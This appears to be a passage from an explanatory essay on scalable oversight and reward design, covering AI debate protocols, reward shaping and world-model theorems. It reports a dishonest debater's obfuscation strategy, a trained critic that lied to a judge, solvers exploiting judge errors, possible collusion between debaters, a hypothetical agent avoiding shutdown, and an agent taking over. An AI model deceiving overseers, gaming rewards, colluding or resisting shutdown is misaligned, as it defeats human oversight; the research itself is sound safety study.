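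The dishonest debater says that the batch is safe because the first 512 folders are safe and so are the other 512. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but not which one, so it picks a half at random to challenge. The dishonest debater divides that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single folder is left, and the judge opens it. In 1,023 of 1,024 debates she finds nothing wrong, and the dishonest debater wins. The rules would have rewarded the honest debater for pointing to the unsafe folder, but it had no way to know which one that was. Training on these results would teach both systems to call the batch safe.

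If the judge distrusted all arguments of this kind, she would also distrust an honest debater defending a safe batch, because it would have to make the same argument. Its opponent could also raise the same objection, that there is a bad folder somewhere but it cannot say where. All the folders in a safe batch are clean, and so are almost all the folders in an unsafe one, so the judge would have to open 512 of them to have even a 50% chance of finding the difference.

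A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. In Barnes and Christiano's logical version, the debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each statement in a similar way, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and only one is false.

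Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. An expert might find one suspicious and still lose the debate, because the suspicion comes from solving many similar problems, which the judge hasn't done. They conclude that if the debaters have limited computation, the judge can trust only claims in a class called MA. These are roughly the claims for which a debater could write out the entire argument and have it verified by a fast checker that can use some randomness.

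### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes ways to reduce the effort that the judge and the honest debater need. In the basic method, one debater writes out every step of its argument, the other reads it all and names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because the honest debater can inspect every step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

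The method applies to questions where a person with enough time could check the complete argument, such as whether every clause of a long contract is sound. On the server, the dishonest debater would have to show the contents of all 1,024 folders and the honest one would have to look through them, which neither had time to do.

People also disagree about individual steps. Suppose a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study because it estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people whether they see a clear flaw, and the debater loses if the share who see one is too far from 75%. This method fails if small errors in many such estimates add up to a large error in the conclusion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that if every estimate is off by at most e, the probability of the final answer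 changes by less than Ke, for some constant K.

The number of human judgements then grows with K², so the method saves no human judgements once K² is as large as the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million human judgements on the one disputed step even if K is 1, and the honest debater is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning. A practical version could probably use far fewer judgements, since the constants were chosen to make the proof work. The requirement that debaters predict human judgement very accurately on every step is harder to relax. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

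### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to debates that examine only part of the argument, but no longer require the honest side to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and divides it into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

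1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover gets a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each combination of true and false sub-claims. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the original claim counts as true (1) or false (0).
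4. If the prover said "too low", it gains this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it gains the reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the debate continues from step 2 with larger rewards. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

The prover therefore gains on average only if it can tell whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the server example, the estimator can assign zero probability to the batch being safe and treat the bad folder as equally likely to be in either half. After repeated halving, it gives the last folder a 1,023/1,024 probability of being clean. Ignoring the scaling of rewards, a prover that says "too low" usually gains 1/1,024 but loses 1,023/1,024 once in 1,024 debates. The dishonest prover that won almost every time under the old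 rules now gains nothing on average.

The general theorem has two parts. In the theorem, ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, as explained below, and d is the number of times the prover can divide a claim.

- An honest prover receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, if its argument is stable and it can answer every sub-claim correctly.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the probability that the prover's answer is right and η is as small as desired.

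A prover that is always right therefore earns about twice as much as one that is right half the time. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even if its argument is unstable or nobody can answer the sub-claims. Both parts hold only on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

The guarantee requires near-perfect training. Suppose the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds, and they reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The prover is then right with probability above 1 − 5ε, but only if that amount is below ε/ρ^(d+1). For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the limit is 1/25,600, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. The assumptions about the honest prover's argument must also hold for all but 1 in 25,600 questions.

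The estimator is hard to find as well. The proof builds it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The bound on the estimator's size is proportional to 2^(3q)/η², among other factors. With 12 sub-claims per round, 2^(3q) is about 69 billion. To separate honest provers from dishonest ones, η must also be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), so 1/η² grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d). The whole argument has only about q^d basic claims. With ρ = 4 and q = 12, the bound grows as 16^d and the argument as 12^d, so the theorem never promises a saving over checking everything. (A much smaller estimator might still work, because this is only an upper limit.)

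### Which arguments are stable

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most e of being misjudged, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. This must hold however the errors are related to each other. (An earlier version of the 2025 paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

Suppose eight of 12 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. On average, at most 8e of the eight supporting studies are misjudged. The claim fails only if at least two are misjudged, which has a probability of at most 8e/2, or 4e. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 4. If all 12 studies supported the drug, ρ would be 2, and if only seven did, it would be 7. Stability is a reasonable requirement because we shouldn't have much confidence in a conclusion that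 depends on one doubtful study.

By contrast, the claim that every folder on the server is safe is false if even one folder is bad, so ρ is 1,024. Repeatedly halving the set of folders reduces ρ to 2 for each division, but the effect multiplies over ten divisions, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to 1/2,048. Training would then be about as slow as if the judge opened folders at random. The prover could give a stable argument that almost all the folders are safe, but the company loses 30 if even one folder is unsafe.

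Many safety claims have this form, for example that a program has no security flaws or that a plan has no harmful side effects. The stability condition is implausible for these claims unless the argument is short or someone finds a different kind of proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some true claims may have only unstable arguments, and that their method rejects such claims as a precaution. In the server example this is tolerable, because the company would compress the files and get 6 instead of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical sub-claims with computer-checkable proofs and reserve prover-estimator debate for less exact evidence.

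### Experiments with language models

In the only experiment in the 2018 paper, debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Results with text were less consistent. Short debates in 2022 did not significantly help human judges, while later studies found benefits mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

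In the most informative recent experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to exploit its mistakes, so the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the solver model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that each solution was wrong.

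| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability is more useful in practice, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

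However, the critic was not honest. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Without a length limit, its criticism fooled the judge so often that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They accept a critic that lies because they discard it after training and keep only the solver, but they worry that the 150-word limit could also exclude valid objections.

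It is less clear how much the critic needs training. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) describes experiments that approximate training by generating several responses and keeping the one that scores best. Choosing among ten responses raised accuracy by 20–40%, and longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. But optimising both debaters worked no better than optimising only the solver against a fixed critic.

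The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

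*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments on four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

These results are weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. In the mathematics experiment, the critic could read the entire solution, as in doubly-efficient debate, and the judge mainly struggled to decide whom to believe. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) presents the first full test of prover-estimator debate using reinforcement learning with a language model, on questions about long texts. Guan and Hou describe it as a study of misaligned incentives, although they designed the rewards to match the theory.

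All these methods also depend on the debaters trying to win. Two AI systems that shared a harmful goal could agree to let a false claim pass, and a judge who relies on their disagreement would have no warning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore intend debate training to start from systems that are not misaligned enough to collude.

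## Should a limited agent be given the true reward function?

In debate training, the designers want true answers but reward each AI system for winning, because nobody can score the truth of the answers directly. A substitute reward can also be useful when the true reward is easy to score. An agent too limited to pursue the true reward well may get better results, by the designer's own standard, if it is given a different reward.

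### An agent that looks one step ahead

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a path. It can take a prize worth 1 or walk past two markers, A and B, to a goal worth 10. Taking the prize or reaching the goal ends the task. The goal is three steps away, and the agent can turn back at either marker. At every step, it adds up the rewards for each plan within its planning range, takes the first step of the best plan, and then plans again. If two plans tie, it prefers the shorter one.

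With the true reward, an agent that looks one step ahead compares a reward of 1 for taking the prize with 0 for walking to A. It takes the prize and has a regret of 9. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for every step towards the goal, walking to A scores 2, so the agent walks to A, then to B, then to the goal, and earns a true reward of 10.

But this progress reward is poorly designed, because it doesn't penalize stepping back. An agent at B that looks three steps ahead can go straight to the goal for 12, or step back to A, return to B and then reach the goal for 0 + 2 + 12 = 14. So it steps back, and because it faces the same choice each time it returns to B, it walks back and forth forever.

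| Steps the agent looks ahead | Result with the true reward | Result with the progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 0 |

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and the agent learned to circle the goal indefinitely. A server agent rewarded for every file it compresses could likewise unpack the files and compress them again.

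### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define a framework for choosing an agent's reward. The designer's reward measures success, while the agent's internal reward guides its behaviour. For a particular agent in a particular environment, the optimal internal reward is

R* = arg max E[U(h) | the agent pursues R],

where the maximum is over a set of candidate rewards R, h is everything that happens, and U(h) is the designer's score for it. If the true reward is one of the candidates, the optimal reward is at least as good.

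Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a limited agent often does strictly better when given a reward other than the true one. They conjecture that an unlimited agent would not benefit from this, because it would already get as much of the true reward as possible.

In their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. In one version, the bird sees a worm only when it reaches the worm's location. It can plan far ahead, but its model of the world keeps no record of where the bird has already looked, so it may search the same empty corridor repeatedly.

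The alternative rewards include a bonus for taking an action the bird has not taken recently in its current location. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there. Sorg and colleagues tried many combinations of weights in simulation, and the best combination weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus at 0.989.

| Bird | Worms per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 600 |
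| Limited, with the true reward | about 1 |
| Limited, with the best internal reward | 7,450 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 11,530 |

The true reward was much worse than no guidance. With the best internal reward, the limited bird ate about 65% as many worms as the bird with a good memory, even though its model still could not predict where the next worm would be.

In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The bonus sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning range, so they did not test what happens when an agent's planning improves but its reward stays the same. The path example shows that a helpful reward can become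 harmful in that case.

Finding a good internal reward also takes a lot of computation. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that the original method, an exhaustive search, does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead presents a method that adjusts the reward gradually while the agent runs.

A more basic limitation is that the designer must be able to score the results. In the bird experiments, the designer only had to count worms. On the company's server, a search that scored agents before the audit would favour whichever reward led them to free the most space.

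### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a goal is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identify a kind of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

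where γ is the discount factor.

In the path example, γ is 1. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 2 at A, 4 at B and 0 at both endings. A step forward to A or B still earns 2, but a step back now loses 2, so walking back and forth earns nothing. The final step earns 10 − 4 = 6, so reaching the goal earns 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 in total, its true value. An agent that looks one step ahead still prefers A to the prize, and an agent with more foresight has no reason to turn back, so both get 10.

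The method works because the potentials cancel. Each one is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves, so over a complete plan only the starting potential remains. That potential is the same for every plan, so the differences in total reward between plans don't change, and neither does the agent's regret. Ng and colleagues also show that if the designer knows nothing else about the environment, no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies the same.

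This guarantee applies to agents that find the best complete plan, but limited agents are the ones that need shaping. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a potential of 5 to a dead end beside the start. An agent that looks one or two steps ahead enters the dead end to collect the 5, then stays because leaving would cost 5. It earns a true reward of 0, but would have earned 1 without shaping. An agent that looks three steps ahead goes to the goal.

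The ideal potential for a state is its value, the most reward the agent can expect from that point on. With this potential, the agent only needs to look one step ahead, because the best action in every state scores zero and any worse action scores below zero. But then the designer has to know the values that the agent could not compute.

Potentials also cannot correct a faulty model. The forgetful bird already planned far ahead, and potentials for the locations it could observe would not have changed its best plan under the same faulty model, so it needed a reward that would. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have used simpler forms of shaping that lack the guarantee.

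### Alignment at a given level of ability

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that "aligned" has any meaning apart from an agent's capacity. He was responding to a proposal by Christiano for building powerful agents in stages. A person trains a weak agent to be aligned, its designers increase its capacity, and the stronger version then trains the next agent. The proposal assumes that an agent can remain aligned after each increase.

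In Armstrong's example, a reward function perfectly matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people have thought of. Each agent in a series passes this reward on to the successor it trains. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over, pushes the world into circumstances nobody imagined, and maximises the reward there, with disastrous results for people. The agent that trained it would agree with what it did, because they have the same objective. Armstrong says alignment failed with the last agent in one sense, and with the first in another.

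Christiano replied that his argument needs only an agent that is trying its best to do what people want. If such an agent could have left people in control but instead chose an objective for its successor that was clearly against human interests, it would not have tried its best. Armstrong answered that working out what people want in exotic circumstances is the core problem, especially since people are easy to manipulate. Christiano thought one could try to help someone, even an alien, without knowing what they want, and that trying to help would be enough to avoid catastrophe. He accepted that a trained agent might behave terribly in unfamiliar situations, but said this could happen even with the correct reward, so he considered it a separate problem of making machine learning reliable.

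Another commenter pointed out that each agent in the proposal maximises only its next reward, like the agent that looks one step ahead. Any long-term planning must come from the overseer's judgement of each action. Where that judgement is poor, the agent should therefore be incompetent, which is less dangerous than skilfully pursuing the wrong objective.

Armstrong's objection is convincing for a fixed reward, because whether the careless progress reward leads to good behaviour depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The objection is weaker against an agent that treats its reward as evidence of what its designer wants. With more foresight, that agent would be better able to see that its designer does not want it to walk back and forth. But training an agent on a progress reward does not ensure that it will treat the reward this way.

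### Treating means as ends

Progress rewards can also arise by accident, when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but eat them to be healthy. A system that cannot distinguish these motives may treat eating vegetables as a goal in itself.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much harm this can do. The agent starts in a waiting state with no reward, which it has only a small probability of leaving at each step. It then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a large reward, and then back to the waiting state.

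Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 100. A learned reward function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 50 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the goal | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 50 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible policy by the true reward.

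The paper's main theorem covers learned rewards that are a weighted average of the true reward and the value of each state. However small the weight on value, the agent ends up with −1 per step if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough. With the numbers above, a 2% weight on value is enough to cause this.

The error is "slight" only compared with the reward of 1,000. To mislead the agent, the learned reward for the stepping stone must be about 11 too high, which is more than the 9.8 per step that the best policy earns. The 2e bound on regret still holds, but it is too loose to be useful when the error is that large.

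Standard methods of learning rewards can produce much more than a 2% mixture. They typically show people two short clips of behaviour and assume that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people may also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant, given unlimited data and single-step clips that together link all the states. In the three-state example, this learned reward leads to the worst policy even when the goal is worth only slightly more than 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

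An environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often and can easily stay in or return to states that are valuable only because of where they lead. The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The game ends when the agent completes the level, and the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

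The same problem could arise with shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, they will prefer steps that bring shutdown closer, and the agent may learn to value those steps for their own sake. It could then get more reward by staying on and repeating them.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards. The shutdown case is hypothetical. But the example does show that rewarding an agent for progress can lead to worse behavior than doing the task the way a person would.

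Using the same values as potentials would avoid the problem, because the agent would be rewarded once for reaching the stepping stone and get nothing extra for staying there. But this works only if the learned reward has the right form. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly when a learned reward only approximated one that would have preserved the best policy.

### Why animals want food

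Natural selection favours animals that leave the most descendants, but animals also want food, warmth and sex. Some economists explain this by treating natural selection as a designer that chooses an animal's utility function. In the model in *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), caring only about reproductive success is best if the animal interprets all its information perfectly. Otherwise, it almost always does better if it also values certain actions for their own sake. Selection can easily favour animals that like carrots, but building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would be much harder.

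Learning from experience wouldn't solve the problem, because an animal has too few offspring to learn which foods help it reproduce, an argument Samuelson and Swinkels credit to the economist Arthur Robson. An appetite for certain nutrients, however, gives the animal feedback at every meal. Robson also argues in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) that a utility function helps individuals adapt quickly to unfamiliar conditions. Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003) that Robson's evolutionary scenarios overlook relevant ideas from other evolutionary research.

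Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, calculate how strong such a drive should be. In their example, an animal chooses an amount x, perhaps of food, and its reproductive success y falls with the square of the distance between x and the ideal amount. Evolutionary history suggests that the ideal is s, while the animal's own observations suggest t. The best choice is λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from evolutionary history. The animal will make this choice if it maximises the expected value of

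y − [λ/(1 − λ)] · (x − s)².

If s is 8, t is 4 and λ is 3/4, the animal chooses 7. As its own information improves, λ should fall and the drive should fade, until the animal cares only about reproductive success. But an inherited drive may not adjust. If the animal learns with certainty that the ideal is 4 while the drive keeps its old strength, it still chooses 7, and its reproductive success is 9 lower than it could have been.

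Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, study an agent with a different limitation. It knows how its actions affect the outcome, but its happiness has a fixed range, and it cannot distinguish options whose expected happiness is almost the same. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the agent misses differences below 0.05. If happiness rises evenly as the agent collects from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, 60 and 64 pieces feel the same. If happiness instead rises from 0 to 1 between 50 and 70 pieces, those two amounts differ by 0.2, which the agent can notice. Happiness should therefore be most sensitive around the results the agent can realistically achieve, and that range should shift as its opportunities change. Rayo and Becker use this to explain why people get used to success and compare themselves with others. Without the limit on perception, any happiness function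 that increased with the outcome would lead to the same choices.

Natural selection tested drives by how many descendants animals actually left, so it did not have to predict which drives would work. A designer who cannot score outcomes has no equivalent test. Even drives that passed natural selection's test can stop working when conditions change. Rayo and Robson give the example of contraception, which lets people satisfy their sex drive without having children, even though the drive evolved because it led to offspring.

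## How competent must an agent be before a guarantee applies?

An inherited drive can replace some of an animal's knowledge, but only while conditions stay the same. A guarantee that relies on the agent's own estimates has a different weakness, because it requires those estimates to be good enough. For an agent that plans perfectly, the competence threshold is half the margin. If its evaluation error is smaller than that, the 2e bound guarantees that it avoids every unacceptable option.

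### A threshold for each decision

The threshold depends on the agent's other options. Suppose the server agent's estimates are within 11 of the truth. Deletion is worth −20 and compression is worth 6, so the margin is 26, the threshold is 13, and the agent qualifies. Now suppose the compression software breaks while the administrator is away. The best acceptable option is then to leave the files alone, which is worth 0. The margin falls to 20 and the threshold to 10. The agent no longer qualifies, although its estimates are as accurate as before and deletion is just as harmful.

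When the margin is small, a wrong choice loses little by the objective the agent is estimating, but it can lose much more by the principal's if the objectives differ. The two AI reviewers had only 0.1 to gain by reporting the danger, while their silence left the company 26 worse off.

Longer plans also make the threshold stricter. If the agent can misjudge the reward for each step by up to e, it can misjudge a plan of T steps by up to Te. If the rewards of two 100-step plans differ by 26, the agent's error must therefore be below 0.13 per step to guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

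Prediction errors grow faster. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent's model goes wrong with probability at most q at each step. By step t, the predicted and actual situations differ with probability at most tq, so the expected reward for that step can be wrong by up to tq. The total error is therefore at most qT(T + 1)/2 over T steps, which is 55q for ten steps and 5,050q for 100. If the margin between two plans is 2, and the estimates for both can be wrong by this much, q must be below about 1.8% for ten-step plans and 0.02% for 100-step plans. These limits assume the worst case. Errors often cancel, and an agent that replans after seeing the results can correct some of them.

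The literature does not seem to contain a general competence threshold, meaning a level of accuracy that is enough for every decision. The half-margin rule suggests why. If an agent overrates one option relative to another by any amount, there can be a decision in which the overrated option is worse by slightly less than that amount, and the agent will choose it. A general threshold would therefore require a minimum margin, which designers might be able to ensure for a narrow job but not for an agent that can do almost anything.

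Known guarantees also differ in how much accuracy they require. The guarantee for the simplest off-switch game requires almost none, while the one for Nayebi's corrigible agent requires scores accurate to within about 0.0007.

### Hazards the agent has never seen

Rare hazards make even a modest threshold hard to reach by experience. If a hazard occurs with probability p in each trial, the probability that an agent never sees it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million hazard, this probability falls to 5% only after about three million trials.

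Suppose deleting a batch is worth 10, except that one batch in a million contains something worth 10 million. Deletion is then worth 0 on average, while compression is still worth 6. An agent that has deleted 100,000 batches has a 90% chance of having seen no harm. In that case, deletion will appear to gain 4 more per batch than compression, and a developer who compared the two policies by their results would choose deletion. The agent would need to delete about 7.5 million batches without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk is low enough to justify deletion.

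An agent can't tell how common the hazard is from seeing it once. One accident in three million trials is consistent, at the 95% level, with any rate between about one in 540,000 and one in 120 million. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 accidents, which means 100 million trials if the rate is one in a million. The trials must also be independent. A million batches from one department may all rely on the same backup system, and would then provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

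Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed to learn about a hazard. If testers know that irreplaceable files are mostly in the legal department, where one batch in 100 contains some, testing 300 batches from that department gives them a 95% chance of finding one that does. Someone who knows what auditors do may not need any trials, because they can work out in advance that deleting the only copy of a financial record is dangerous. An agent could do the same if it had a good enough model of the world.

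### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent cannot be good at a wide range of long-term goals without learning how its actions change the world. In the paper's setting, the world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal may be a single state to reach, a series of sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series.

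A bounded agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The proof uses only the agent's choices to measure what it knows, so nobody has to look inside the agent or ask it for a prediction. Suppose someone wants to find out how often deleting a batch leads to a complaint. They offer the agent a goal that it can achieve either by deleting 50 batches with at most k complaints or by deleting 50 batches with more than k. The agent must commit to one option with its first action. If the true complaint rate is 20%, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 9 or less and "at most k" when k is 10 or more. The switch at 10 out of 50 reveals the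 rate.

If P is the true probability of some transition, the estimate that anyone can recover from the agent's choices is within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

of P. The table gives this limit for P = 0.2.

| Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.253 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best success rate on goals of depth 501 must know as much, by this measure, as a perfect agent at depth 51. For agents that almost never fail, the error shrinks faster than the table shows, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

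On the server, compression is better than deletion if the chance of destroying irreplaceable records is above 2/15. If the true chance for some type of batch is 40%, an estimate can be about 0.27 too low and still lead to the right choice. The theorem guarantees this accuracy for a perfect agent at depth 8. If the true chance is 15%, the estimate can be only about 0.017 too low, and the guarantee requires a depth of about 920.

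An agent that has to foresee the audit must therefore be competent at goals that extend as far as the audit, such as freeing space and then passing the audit. Skill at immediate goals isn't enough. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next step while its choices reveal nothing about any transition probability.

Rare hazards are another exception. If one deletion in a million causes a disaster, "no disasters" is the better bet for any series of up to about 693,000 deletions. An agent can make every such bet correctly while treating the disaster as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents that sometimes fail, or that handle only goals of limited depth, may not need to learn about rare transitions.

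The theorem also doesn't constrain an agent's values. An agent could predict the audit perfectly and still choose actions only by how much space they free. Its behaviour must contain the information, but the agent might not use it to plan. Developers could still extract the model and use it to check an agent's plans for harmful effects, which Richens and colleagues suggest as a way to oversee agents that know more than their supervisors.

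### Random choices and average performance

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts randomly and can see the complete state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent could toss a coin to choose between two opposite goals and then pursue the chosen one perfectly. It would always achieve at least half the best success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about its world model.

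One half is the closest this work comes to a general threshold. It is the level of competence at which an agent must know about the world, but reaching it does not show that the agent is safe. Cifuentes attributes the value to a proof that relies on choices between two alternatives.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know the underlying world. The same applies to the server agent if its rewards depend only on what it can see.

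Tests of real agents usually measure average performance, which allows complete failure on some goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals however much training they had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate in the theorem.

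*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version for average regret, which measures how far the agent's success rate falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the best. For a choice between two options, this regret is the probability of choosing the worse option, multiplied by the difference between their success rates and divided by the higher rate. If the options succeed 90% and 10% of the time, an agent with 2% regret chooses the worse one about 2% of the time. If they succeed 51% and 49% of the time, an agent with the same regret chooses the worse one 51% of the time. The same regret can therefore mean that the agent chooses reliably or no better than chance, depending on how far apart the success rates are.

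An average regret of 2% over many goals also permits total failure on one goal in 50. Nayebi's limit on the average error in the agent's model includes a term at least as large as the average regret, however deep the goals are, so more depth can't make up for poor average performance as it did for a high failure rate in the original theorem. No result of this kind guarantees that an agent will learn distinctions that its goals never test. For example, a perfect score on tests that never include an audit is no evidence that the agent can foresee one.

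### When conditions change

An agent may also have to work in conditions that differ from its training. Suppose old files on the company's server are usually safe to delete because an administrator backs them up every December. An agent that has learned only that old files are safe to delete will keep deleting them after the backups stop. To adapt, it needs to know that the backups made deletion safe.

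Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its choices must contain an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent is always optimal, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. An approximate model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret under such changes.

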